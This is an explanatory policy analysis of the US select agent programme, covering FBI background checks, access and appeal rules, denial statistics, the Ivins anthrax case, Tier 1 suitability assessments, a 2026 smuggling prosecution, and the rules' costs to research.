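Justice Department descriptions have sometimes failed to separate suspects from restricted persons. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) stated that the FBI group must designate suspects as restricted persons. Weyant and Snyder listed the suspicion grounds under "Prohibited Categories", and Walker and Cassidy called them "restrictors" along with everything else. The statute and the regulation have more authority than a report or a set of slides, and both let the health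 agencies decide whether to approve a suspect. But if FBI staff report every kind of finding under the same label, health officials may rarely feel free to approve one. Doing so would also mean overruling the department that knows the most about the case.

There are still reasons to leave the decision with CDC and USDA. A suspicion may rest on a single informant or a distant association, and the health agencies can weigh it against the work the person would do. They can also limit access instead of refusing it. And if a police agency both assembled the suspicion and ruled on it, it would not have to persuade anyone else. How effective this protection is depends on whether health officials see enough of the evidence to form their own view, which the published rules do not guarantee. The statute requires the Attorney General to notify the Secretary whether a person falls into a category, but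 that requirement does not mention sharing the underlying files.

### What counts as access

Someone has access if they possess a select agent or can gain possession of one. Vos would have access if she held a vial of *Brucella* or had the key to an otherwise unprotected freezer that contained one. A laboratory therefore needs approval for everyone who can open the freezer, even if it only stores select agents.

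While she waits for approval, Vos can enter the laboratory and watch her colleagues work, as long as an approved person escorts her continuously. The escort must be able to stop her from reaching the agents. CDC's *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)*, published in the programme's early years, says an escort needs "the means and ability" to do this. Someone in an office down the corridor would not qualify. The laboratory must log her name, the escort's name and the time of entry.

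Cleaners and repair workers also regularly need to enter areas where agents are kept. The laboratory can use only approved staff for this work, provide an escort, add a barrier such as a second lock or an alarm, or move the agents to another registered area. Even the programme's own inspectors need an escort. In an emergency, firefighters and paramedics may enter without one, but the laboratory must then account for its agents as soon as it can.

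A restricted person may also enter the area in some circumstances, for example to repair equipment. The Responsible Official must approve the visit, staff must secure every select agent beforehand, and an approved escort must watch the visitor throughout. The legal ban covers the agents, not the room, so a university can keep employing a technician who has failed the check.

Under this definition, a laboratory with good locks and few keys needs fewer approved people than one where everybody can open every freezer. By limiting who can reach the agents, a laboratory can reduce both its paperwork and its exposure to insiders.

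### Appeals and secret evidence

If CDC refuses Vos, she has 180 calendar days to appeal to the Secretary of HHS. *Administrative review*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires her to appeal in writing and state the facts she relies on. She stays barred during the appeal. A laboratory that loses its registration has 30 days to appeal, as individuals did until 2012.

She must bring the appeal herself, even though her university may have more money for lawyers and a strong interest in the result. A 2006 edition of USDA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations expressly barred laboratories from appealing the refusal of an individual's access, and the current HHS rule gives the right to appeal only to the individual.

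An appeal against a mandatory refusal can succeed only if Vos shows that she is not a restricted person, for example because the FBI has confused her with someone else or a court has since overturned the conviction. She can ask the FBI for a copy of her record to check. Arguing that she is trustworthy won't help, because the Secretary has no power to approve a restricted person. When Weyant and Snyder wrote, CDC and USDA forwarded these appeals to the Attorney General. The current rule doesn't mention this step, though HHS presumably still has to ask the FBI about a disputed record.

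Suspicion is harder to challenge, because the evidence may be secret. The 2002 Act deals with this at two stages.

During Vos's appeal within HHS, the Secretary may consider information *ex parte*, meaning without showing it to her, to the extent that disclosure could compromise national security or a law enforcement investigation. The Act does not require the Secretary to give her a summary of that information, so she might have to set out the factual basis of her appeal without knowing what the government believes she did.

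The Secretary's decision is final within the government, but Vos can then go to federal court. There, the government can submit a written request, which she does not see, for the judge to read sensitive documents in private. The judge may agree if the government makes a sufficient case. If the judge decides that Vos should see some of the material so that she can respond, the government can delete specified items or substitute a summary. If the judge orders the release of something the government considers harmful, the government can appeal without waiting for the main case to end.

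The court stage offers Vos more than the HHS stage because an independent judge can read the evidence and may require the government to give her something she can respond to. But the judge reviews a decision already made, and a postdoctoral contract may well run out before the court rules. The safeguards are also weakest when the grounds for refusal are vague. Someone the FBI wrongly lists as a felon can produce the court record, but someone suspected of working for a foreign government may have nothing specific to rebut.

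Appeals are rare, but many have succeeded. Weyant and Snyder counted 51 since the checks began. The government upheld the restriction in 30 and overturned it in 21. Two in five is a high rate of reversal for categories that are supposed to be matters of record. People with a good case are the most likely to appeal, so the rate would be lower if everyone refused had appealed. Still, it seems that the databases were wrong or out of date, or that analysts misread them, often enough for the right of appeal to matter.

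### How many people fail, and how long the check takes

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. The FBI's July figure of 10,736 people under monitoring is higher, possibly because it counts some people more than once.

The programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals and approvals for people who work at more than one laboratory. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons that year. The report gives no total for completed checks, but the approvals and restrictions add up to 4,228 decisions, which implies a denial rate of 0.43%, or about one in 235. The true denial rate per check is probably a little higher, because one check can support approvals at several laboratories.

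The FBI's totals since it began the checks in 2003 give a similar picture.

| Period | Checks | Restricted persons | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2003 to Weyant and Snyder's briefing | 28,593 | 158 | 0.55% |
| From that briefing to July 2024 | 59,943 | 342 | 0.57% |
| Whole period to July 2024 | 88,536 | 500 | 0.56% |
| Calendar year 2024 (approvals plus restrictions) | 4,228 | 18 | 0.43% |

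The second row is the difference between the two FBI totals, so it is accurate only if both briefings counted checks the same way. Over the whole period the FBI completed roughly 4,200 checks a year, close to the number of approvals in 2024.

These rates are per check, not per person. Someone who has worked with anthrax since 2003 has passed several checks, and each one counts toward the total. The share of people the FBI has ever restricted must therefore be higher than 0.56%, though the totals are not enough to calculate how much higher.

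The count of 18 also covers only restricted persons, so it leaves out anyone the agencies refused at their discretion. Nor does it include people who never applied. The questions on form FD-961 make clear that a felony conviction is disqualifying, and a laboratory is unlikely to put forward someone it expects to fail. Weyant and Snyder recorded 1,143 cancelled applications, seven times the number of restrictions, but gave no reasons for the cancellations. Most may have been routine, such as a job offer that fell through, but some applicants may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal.

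Immigration status was the most common reason for restriction in 2024, accounting for seven of the 18 cases. An expired visa disqualifies someone under the law, but it is poor evidence that they want to spread a disease.

The best official figures on the speed of the checks are old. When the checks began in April 2003, only 11% of applications arrived by the deadline, and the FBI eventually received 3,948 with missing or unusable information. The staff doing the checks then fell from 18 to nine, which cut capacity from 1,200 checks a month to 500 just before laboratories had to comply. By November 2003, 3,855 applications were pending, 628 of them for more than 45 days.

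It cut the number pending to 401 by June 2004. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the group was then routinely finishing applications in 45 days or less, but also gave 45 days as the average. Both statements can be exactly right only if nearly every check took the same time, so about six weeks is the safest reading. That period began once the FBI had a complete application and did not include the time CDC or USDA took to decide. This wait could use up much of a short research visit. Since then the FBI has introduced new software and the annual workload has been fairly steady, so the 2004 figure is a weak guide to how long Vos would wait today.

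### What a records check can and cannot find

The check is good at finding facts that officials have already recorded. It can reveal a warrant, a lapsed visa, a place on the no-fly list, or a felony conviction in another state that the applicant left off the form. Fingerprints make it hard to use a false name. The classified databases can also connect an applicant to an investigation before any charges are brought. With the arrest alerts, the FBI does not have to wait three years to learn of a new offence.

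The check is weaker where records are incomplete. The only foreign police files Walker and Cassidy listed are Canada's, so a Dutch conviction might not appear unless Vos admitted it or it had reached an American database some other way. The mental health records they named come from the military and veterans' systems, which would hold nothing about most civilians. The inspector general reported that in 2003 the group had trouble getting the information it needed about applicants with criminal histories or mental health issues. Drug use is even harder to detect. Unless the police have caught someone, the FBI largely depends on that person to report it on a form, and doing so could lose them their job.

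The check leaves out some of what an employer would most want to know. The FBI does not routinely interview Vos, her former supervisors or her friends. Congress also told the Attorney General to search the databases for the "sole purpose" of finding out whether a person fits the legal categories. Large debts, a bitter dispute with a colleague or a sudden interest in working alone at night do not fit any of them. CDC could act on such information under its power to protect public health, but would have to get it from someone other than the FBI.

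A search of past records also cannot reveal what a person has not yet done, as Representative Green pointed out in 1999. A scientist with a clean history who forms a plan in secret will pass the first check and every renewal. For Tier 1 agents, the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added a suitability assessment by the employer, which partly addresses this problem.

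## Insiders who pass the check, and the employer's own assessment

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that an Army scientist who worked with anthrax sent the letters of 2001, though no court ever tested the evidence. If the report is right, a search of police and immigration files was unlikely to expose him, and his coworkers were more likely to notice that something was wrong. Since 2012 the government has required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess their own staff, and the anthrax case was a major reason for this requirement.

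### The case against Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins developed anthrax vaccines at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Fort Detrick, Maryland. In 1997 he created a batch of spores of the Ames strain, which he kept in a flask labelled RMR-1029. In 2007 investigators concluded from genetic tests that the spores in the letters descended from this batch.

That conclusion greatly reduced the number of suspects. Over the whole investigation, agents looked into 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth, but few had ever had access to the flask or to the small live samples that Ivins had sent to two other laboratories. Agents interviewed those who had, checked their alibis and laboratory notebooks, gave some of them polygraph tests, and ruled out everyone except Ivins.

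The other evidence was circumstantial:

- In the days before each mailing, Ivins worked alone late at night in the laboratory that held the flask. He had not kept such hours before, did not keep them afterwards, and could not give investigators a legitimate reason for them.
- His vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and revived after them.
- The envelopes came from a batch sold at post offices in and around Frederick, Maryland, where he lived.
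- The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, outside the offices of a sorority chapter. Ivins admitted an obsession with that sorority, and he had a habit of driving long distances to post letters under false names.
- In 2002 he gave the FBI samples from his flask that investigators later considered questionable.

Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment.

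That year the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to review its scientific methods. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain but found the link to Ivins's flask weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from that flask, RMR-1029, but did not prove it. The same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture, and investigators had not rigorously explored this possibility. The FBI's instructions to laboratories on preparing comparison samples were also too imprecise to ensure that they all followed the same procedure.

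The National Research Council's review also weakened the Justice Department's argument for excluding other people, which was partly that they lacked the skill to make such pure spores. The review found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time required, and the time could have been anything from two or three days to several months. The committee did not examine the emails, interviews or laboratory hours, and took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

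These doubts matter more for deciding who did it than for deciding how to protect laboratories. The Ames strain came from a single cow that died in Texas in 1981, and the Department of Justice reported that nobody had recorded another natural outbreak of it. The mailer therefore almost certainly started with a laboratory's stock. Either someone with access misused it, or someone without access got hold of it.

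### Whether the FBI's check would have stopped him

The FBI did not yet check laboratory workers in 2001. If it had, Ivins would have passed unless he fell into one of the legal categories of restricted person, and little in the Justice Department's account suggests that he did.

He had burgled two of the sorority's houses and stolen ritual material, including a cipher. A burglary conviction would probably have barred him, but the summary mentions no conviction. His psychiatric history was more alarming. In July 2008 he made threats in a therapy session. One of the mental health providers who heard them stated in court papers that he had a history of homicidal threats dating back to graduate school, and that an earlier psychiatrist had called him homicidal. Even this history would not have barred him without a formal ruling or a committal to an institution.

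Ivins still had an office at USAMRIID in November 2007, more than four years after the FBI's check became compulsory. If he was still handling select agents after 2003, as his job suggests, he must have passed the check while others at the FBI were looking for the anthrax mailer.

His employer could have learned more. A federal court allowed a panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff to read Ivins's medical records. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, because the Justice Department had already named Ivins, but it still identified a specific opportunity that the Army had missed. In a report completed in 2010, it concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance when the Army hired him, had the Army known of it, and that officials could have found the information if they had pursued it.

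The investigation also showed that suspicion can fall on the wrong person. Early on, many people told the FBI they suspected another former USAMRIID researcher, and by August 2002 the public knew he was under investigation. He had worked with the Ames strain, knew how to spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions for Cipro, an antibiotic used against anthrax. But biodefence specialists often devised such attacks for training exercises, and he had an infection that explained the Cipro. The FBI eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. Employers who ask staff to report on one another should expect some plausible but mistaken reports.

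### The Army's programme and the advisory board's objections

The Army responded with *biological surety*, a programme to protect pathogens from theft and misuse while keeping the work safe. It borrowed the idea from the military's controls on nuclear and chemical weapons. An official at each laboratory must certify people as reliable before they can work with the agents, and can withdraw the certification later.

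Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012), several of whom worked at USAMRIID, described the screening in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. New staff have a medical examination, a urine test for drugs and alcohol, and a behavioural health screening meant to identify conduct that could threaten national security. The Defense Department then monitors them continuously for changes in their health, mental state, and use of drugs and alcohol.

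Many government scientists also need a background investigation, which can take three to 24 months. The most thorough kind, which supports a Top Secret clearance, covers where people have lived and worked, their finances, references, foreign contacts, psychological health and any misuse of computer systems. The FBI's select agent check covers only a fraction of this. Shurtleff and colleagues noted that some institutions require nothing beyond the FBI's check.

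After Ivins's death, the government had to decide whether universities and companies should adopt a programme like the Army's. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises it on the misuse of biological research. In May 2009 the board published *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, which advised against a compulsory national programme.

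The board's main reason was the shortage of evidence that reliability screening could identify a dangerous insider. It also feared that the burden would drive scientists and institutions out of the field. It thought laboratories should instead check references and credentials more carefully when hiring, and their leaders should make it normal for staff to raise concerns. It wanted laboratories to hire emotionally stable people with sound judgement, a good attitude to safety and no record of professional misconduct. The board also recommended shortening the select agent list or dividing it by risk.

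Simple arithmetic supports the board's doubts about prediction. A test that detected every dangerous person and wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100 would be far better than any real psychological screening. But if one of the 8,902 people with approval at the end of 2024 were dangerous, the test would flag that person and about 89 harmless people, who would lose their jobs if employers dismissed everyone flagged.

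The Army's approach is still defensible, because an employer can talk to the people it flags, restrict their access for a month, or give them other work instead of dismissing them. These are modest burdens if the alternative is an anthrax attack. Continuous monitoring also lets a supervisor respond to a crisis as it develops, so the employer does not have to predict behaviour years in advance. The board was right that nobody had shown this approach to work, but attacks by laboratory insiders are so rare that it would also be hard to show that it fails.

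### How Tier 1 divided the list

President Obama signed Executive Order 13546 in July 2010. It required HHS and USDA to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, call them Tier 1, and protect them more strictly than the rest. It also required the two departments to consider shortening the list, and set up a panel of federal experts to advise on which agents belonged in Tier 1, how to ensure that staff were reliable, and what physical and computer security the laboratories needed. HHS and USDA issued the final rules in October 2012.

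Thirteen of the 61 entries in the list that Morse printed in January 2015 were Tier 1. They included the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses, botulinum toxin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. Ricin and monkeypox virus were select agents but not Tier 1.

The government divided the list of agents, as the advisory board had wanted, and exempted most of them from the new requirements. For Tier 1 agents, however, it made reliability screening compulsory, which the board had opposed. The rules were still much less prescriptive than the Army's programme, because they let each employer decide what the screening should consist of.

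### What a Tier 1 laboratory must do

Suppose Ingrid Vos, the Dutch postdoc whose application the FBI checked, now wants to work with the plague bacterium. Her existing approval from CDC is no longer enough, because her university must also carry out a suitability assessment. Under the 2012 rules, the university must:

- write down how it will assess people before they get access
- have a procedure for staff to report incidents or conditions, their own or a colleague's, that could affect someone's ability to work safely or protect the agents
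- train staff in how to make these reports and what happens afterwards
- monitor everyone's suitability throughout their access
- brief staff every year on insider threats, including how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour
- have its Responsible Official share relevant information with the university's safety and security staff

The rules set no standard for the assessment and do not require a drug test, a psychological examination or a review of someone's debts. One university might interview Vos at length and call three former supervisors, while another might verify her degree and ask her to sign a form. An inspector could check either university's procedure but could not easily tell whether its judgement of her was sound.

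Vos also has less protection against her university than against the government. She can appeal to the Secretary of HHS if CDC refuses her access, but if the university decides that she is unsuitable, she has to rely on its internal procedures and on employment law.

The other Tier 1 duties concern the building. At least three barriers, such as a locked building, a locked laboratory and a locked freezer, must stand between an intruder and the agents, and each must add to the delay. The laboratory must monitor at least one barrier, at all hours and in all weather, to detect anyone who gets around it. Only people approved by CDC or USDA may pass the last barrier. An intrusion alarm must protect the registered rooms and any area that gives easy access to them, unless someone is physically present. Whoever watches the alarm must know how to interpret it and call for help. Guards or police must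 be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must hold until they do. Outside normal working hours, people may enter only with specific approval from the Responsible Official or a deputy. The rules for smallpox are stricter, and require a Top Secret clearance for anyone with independent access.

Most of these physical measures would not have hindered Ivins. Barriers and alarms delay people without access, and he could open the doors. The limit on after-hours work is the most relevant, since he spent those nights alone with the flask. But approval for such work can be standing, and a senior vaccine researcher would probably have received it. His hours would have looked suspicious only to someone who compared them with his usual pattern, and scientists work late for many innocent reasons. The rules also do not require a second person in the room, whose presence would have made it much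 harder for him to grow and dry spores unnoticed.

The suitability assessment would have had a better chance, but only if USAMRIID had asked about his psychiatric history and acted on the answer. The 2012 rules do not require an employer to do either.

### Who passes information to whom

Tier 1 rules make the employer a third judge of whether someone can be trusted, alongside the FBI and the health agencies. Each sees different information about the person.

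| Information | Who usually has it first | Where it goes under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A felony indictment or conviction | FBI | To CDC or USDA, which must end the person's access |
| An arrest without an indictment | FBI | No rule sends it to the employer |
| Threats, heavy drinking or erratic behaviour at work | Colleagues | To the employer, through its own reporting procedure |
| Suspicious activity that may be a crime | The employer | To the police or the FBI |
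| A decision by the employer to end someone's access | The employer | To CDC or USDA immediately, with the reasons |

Information moves more freely towards the government than away from it. Suppose the police arrest Vos after a violent argument and release her without charge. The FBI receives an alert, and her approval stands. Her university might want to know about the arrest for its own assessment, but nothing in the select agent rules requires the FBI to share it, so the university depends on Vos or a colleague to report it. There are good reasons for this restraint, since an arrest does not prove wrongdoing and employers have no general right to police intelligence, but it means the university may have to judge her character without knowing about the arrest.

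The employer must explain to CDC why it has ended someone's access, so CDC can learn about troubling behaviour that a records check misses.

This depends on the employer making a clear decision. If Vos's supervisors have vague worries and she leaves for another job, the university may report only that she has left. For Tier 1 work, her new laboratory must make its own assessment, but it may learn about the worries only if it calls her former colleagues and they speak openly.

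Employers also have reasons not to examine their staff too closely. A laboratory may depend on one or two specialists, and a senior scientist brings in money and prestige. Ivins was one of the country's leading anthrax experts, and in 2002 the FBI itself was collecting comparison samples from him. Most junior colleagues would be reluctant to report someone in that position.

Doctors and therapists often know the most but have no formal role in the system. The two therapists who ran Ivins's group session heard him threaten people in July 2008, when agents were already investigating him. If clinicians shared more with employers, employers would learn some of this earlier. But scientists would also have a strong reason to avoid treatment, and employers might then know less about the people they most need to worry about.

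### The Rocky Mountain Laboratories charges

In June 2026 federal prosecutors charged two researchers at Rocky Mountain Laboratories, a high-containment NIH site in Montana, with conspiring to smuggle monkeypox virus into the United States and lying to officials. *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out the allegations, which the government has yet to prove.

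Prosecutors allege that the two men landed in Detroit on 25 January 2026 after a trip to the Republic of Congo, where there was an outbreak of the disease. They were carrying a large plastic case, which they told customs officers held diagnostic and testing equipment. Officers found 113 vials in it. The FBI had tested 20 of the vials by the time the men were charged. Seventeen contained deactivated monkeypox virus, one chickenpox virus and two only human DNA. Drew reported in *Two NIH scientists in Montana charged with ‘smuggling’ virus* that 13 samples belonged to clade 1, a type of monkeypox virus that requires a USDA permit to transport, and that court documents described the samples as non-infectious.

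A lawyer for one of the men told the Montana broadcaster KPAX that the aim was allegedly to further research on the disease (*Rocky Mountain Laboratory scientists accused of unlawful transportation of virus samples*). A dozen scientists interviewed for The Spokesman-Review's *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* thought any offence concerned paperwork and posed no danger to the public.

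The men are charged with conspiracy and false statements, and the prosecutors' announcement mentions no offence under the select agent rules. That is consistent with the science, because clade 1 monkeypox virus is a select agent but a properly inactivated sample is not. The virus is also not in Tier 1, so working with it would not by itself have required the men to undergo a suitability assessment, though their laboratory's other work might have.

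The case mainly concerns a trusted scientist carrying material outside the laboratory. The locks, alarms and entry logs in Montana could not control what someone packed in Brazzaville. The system had to rely on the travellers' honesty and the alertness of customs officers, who said one of the men seemed nervous.

The case also shows how an employer can respond to an unproven allegation. NIH told KPAX that it had learned of the incident in January. NIH then restricted access to the affected areas, audited the laboratory's samples and took what it called appropriate personnel actions, more than four months before the charges became public. An employer can act this early because it does not have to wait for an indictment.

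A week before prosecutors announced the charges, one of Montana's senators wrote to the HHS inspector general about a whistleblower's complaint of misconduct at the laboratory, according to the Office of Senator Tim Sheehy's *DOJ Charges Scientists from Rocky Mountain Laboratory with Smuggling Monkeypox* (2026). The complaint is also unproven. The senator's statement does not indicate whether the whistleblower had first tried the laboratory's own reporting procedure, which would help considerably in judging how well peer reporting works there.

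## What the rules cost research

Laboratories that hold select agents also develop vaccines and treatments for the diseases those agents cause. Morse credits two scientists, Casadevall and Relman, with warning that rules which slow this work could leave people more exposed to an attack or a natural outbreak. Researchers have tried to measure how much the rules have hindered research by counting papers and questioning scientists. With either method, it is hard to separate the effects of the rules from those of everything else that changed after the anthrax letters, especially the sudden increase in funding.

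### Papers and authors before and after 2002

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known measurement of the rules' effect on research. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, used *bibliometrics*, the statistical study of publications, to compare research on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the two laws. Its control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and other infections but is not a select agent. If papers had become more expensive to produce across microbiology, the increase should appear in the *Klebsiella* figures too.

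The team excluded papers that the rules could not have affected, such as review articles, and separated studies that needed live, virulent pathogens from those that did not. It counted each year's papers, authors and new authors, and used joint authorship to map which institutions worked together. Its funding figures came from two research grant databases, one from NIH and one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It also telephoned researchers to ask whether the patterns matched their experience.

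By most of these measures the field grew. After 2002, more papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, and new authors entered the field faster. More institutions took part, and they collaborated more. The work spread out, although some people had expected a few well-equipped institutions to become gatekeepers. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that there was no mass exodus of American scientists and that the US Army became much more collaborative. A later study, *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications*, also recorded a significant rise in anthrax vaccine papers after 2000, with the United States in the lead.

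The government was spending far more on the subject, so this growth doesn't show that the rules were harmless. The field might have grown faster without them.

Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola and fell for anthrax, and American teams dropped some foreign institutions while working more closely with others. The fall for anthrax occurred only in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. The select agent rules affect that research least, so they do not explain the fall well. Export licences might explain it better, but Morse points out that the study did not establish whether difficulty in getting them played a significant part.

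Most of the researchers interviewed by telephone thought collaboration had increased since 2002. They also said it had become slower and more tedious because of restrictions on shipping organisms, particularly abroad, and on entering laboratories.

As a warning sign, the team found that people who published on select agents left the field at a higher rate after 2002, while Klebsiella researchers did not. Morse suggests that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed subjects after finishing their degrees.

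### What the fall in papers per dollar means

The study's most striking result was a loss of efficiency. Morse gives the average number of papers per million dollars of funding, which lets readers calculate the cost per paper.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
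| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But Klebsiella papers also became about 50% more expensive, and the select agent rules cannot have caused that. Dividing each increase by the increase for Klebsiella removes the general trend:

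- for anthrax, (17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) = 3.7
- for Ebola, (14 ÷ 6) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) = 1.5

If anthrax research had followed the same trend as Klebsiella research, a paper would have cost about $90,000 after 2002 instead of $333,000. An Ebola paper would have cost about $109,000 instead of $167,000.

These results are imprecise because the original figures were rounded to whole numbers. An average reported as 3 papers could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5. Rounding alone means the adjusted increase could be between 2.9 and 4.8 times for anthrax, and between 1.3 and 1.8 times for Ebola. Discover reported that the control's figures had stayed the same. If so, no adjustment is needed, but this contradicts Morse, whose account is more specific.

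Morse had three objections to blaming the rules for the whole increase:

- The study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, and animals, especially primates, had become more expensive.
- Animal studies in high-containment laboratories cost more than other work.
- Universities had begun to make scientists charge more of their salaries to research grants.

The salary objection is the weakest, since Klebsiella researchers have salaries too and the comparison should remove most of the effect. The other two are harder to dismiss. Much of the new money was for vaccines and drugs, which companies cannot test by exposing people to Ebola. The Food and Drug Administration instead accepts evidence from animals under a rule from 2002, the year of the Bioterrorism Act. Shurtleff and colleagues explain that these studies need more staff and far more documentation than basic research.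 A million dollars spent on such a study may produce one paper, or none, even if it leads to a useful drug.

The speed of the funding increase is another problem. In *Bioterrorism Research*, Miller described the billions the government released as unprecedented and reported fears that some would be wasted. When a budget grows that quickly, laboratories have to hire staff and buy equipment before they can publish, so papers per dollar would probably fall even without new rules.

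Anthrax and Ebola were subject to the same rules, and the difference between them has two possible explanations. Ebola laboratories already had strict controls on entry, so the rules may have added less to their costs. Alternatively, anthrax may have attracted more of the expensive vaccine work because it was the weapon used in 2001, in which case the rules did not cause the difference. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

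The rules very likely made research more expensive, since the scientists doing the work described specific things they had to buy and forms they had to fill in. But the adjusted figures of 3.7 and 1.5 are more likely too high than too low. They also predate the Tier 1 rules of 2012, so they don't include any costs those rules added.

### What scientists told the surveys

Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre that works on national security, surveyed select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005. More than 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate at home and abroad. About 40% said they had used research money for the security upgrades the rules required.

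In 2006 the Stimson Center, a policy institute, found that researchers mainly complained about the time and cost of security, bureaucracy, the tedium of counting samples, and obstacles to working with foreigners.

In another survey, published in 2009 by Victoria Sutton, a law professor at Texas Tech University, 93.4% of investigators thought the government should regulate these agents. Respondents also considered the FBI's check the most effective part of the rules, though Morse's wording leaves it unclear whether the 93.4% refers to both opinions. Many feared that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers.

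Morse reports all three surveys without their sample sizes or response rates, so the percentages are better evidence of what researchers complained about than of how common each complaint was. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey. Surveys of current select agent researchers also leave out those who had already given up the work, whose experience was probably worse.

The answers are still consistent. Scientists accepted regulation in principle and thought well of the FBI's part in it. They complained mostly about security equipment, inventories and paperwork, which are CDC's and USDA's responsibility. But their good opinion of the FBI's check does not prove that it works, because researchers who have passed it have little way of knowing whom it has stopped.

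In 2010, Elizabeth Casman, who led the Carnegie Mellon study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists thought paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Laboratories were spending money meant for experiments on cameras, guards and walls. Researchers had to record exact volumes even when they moved droplets of virus or bacteria between containers in the same laboratory. Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist at Louisiana State University who was also interviewed in 2010, said it was becoming "grossly impossible to do meaningful research". Casman thought cutting this paperwork was the best place to start.

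### Destroyed collections and scientists who left

A collection of microbes gathered over decades can be impossible to replace. Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their collections rather than register when the rules took effect. If so, scientists lost strains that might have helped them study how a pathogen evolves or trace the source of an outbreak.

Nobody has counted the losses. Morse, whose agency ran the programme, says its staff worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections. He adds that some collections may have disappeared earlier for lack of steady funding, and that others may have closed because the rules made them too expensive to maintain. The rules would still be responsible for those closures, though the curators' motive would be money rather than reluctance to register.

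After the laws passed, several prominent scientists announced that they would stop working with select agents rather than comply. They were too few to show up in the Carnegie Mellon figures, which recorded more new authors than before. But a new graduate student and an expert with 30 years of experience each count as one author, so the figures could miss a serious loss of knowledge.

Some researchers can keep working by using weakened strains. The programme has excluded many of these from its rules, including vaccine strains of anthrax and plague, and Morse says this has helped research on many agents. The exclusions are less useful to researchers who need to know how the dangerous strains behave.

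### The Butler case and the fear of prosecution

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. The FBI investigated, and prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Most of those counts involved money from research contracts, and a few involved a shipment of plague bacteria to Tanzania. He received a two-year prison sentence.

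Other scientists could see that a report of missing vials had led prosecutors to examine Butler's contracts and parcels, though none of his convictions was for failing the FBI's records check or for possessing plague bacteria as a restricted person. The programme relies on reports of missing vials. If scientists think reporting a lost vial could send them to prison, some may be tempted to correct the inventory without telling anyone.

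Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among prominent bioscientists after the first prosecutions. It cited a man who had faced prison and large fines, and whose record might end his hopes of a military career. Respondents to Sutton's survey worried that such fear could defeat the purpose of the rules.

The fear has continued since the Butler case. In interviews published in 2018, several people said that the risk of fines for paperwork mistakes pushed some researchers towards other pathogens. It also contributed to decisions by veterinary laboratories to give up their registrations. Referrals for fines are rare, so laboratories probably overestimate this risk. But a small laboratory that rarely handles a select agent has little reason to accept even a slight risk of a large fine.

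### Costs since the 2012 and 2017 rules

Those interviews come from *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018), a project for the US Air Force Academy. The team spoke to researchers, safety staff, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories to identify the kinds of cost that the rules create, including work that never happens because of them. It did not try to estimate totals or how common each problem was, and it warned that it had consulted a limited number of people. The results are best treated as examples, but they are more recent than the surveys and distinguish more clearly between different rules.

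Interviewees said that maintaining physical security equipment cost about as much as buying it. Institutions with Defense Department funding often had strong enough barriers before 2012, so the Tier 1 rules added little. Veterinary diagnostic laboratories had more difficulty because they were about 40 years old on average and no federal grants paid for the upkeep. Security costs were a major reason many laboratories closed their select agent programmes, some after the 2005 rules and others after the 2012 rules.

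Smaller vaccine companies mostly avoid these costs by hiring contract laboratories. The laboratories raise their fees to cover security, and the companies pass the fees on to the government agencies that fund them. Unless the biodefence budget grows, the government then has less to spend on research.

#### People

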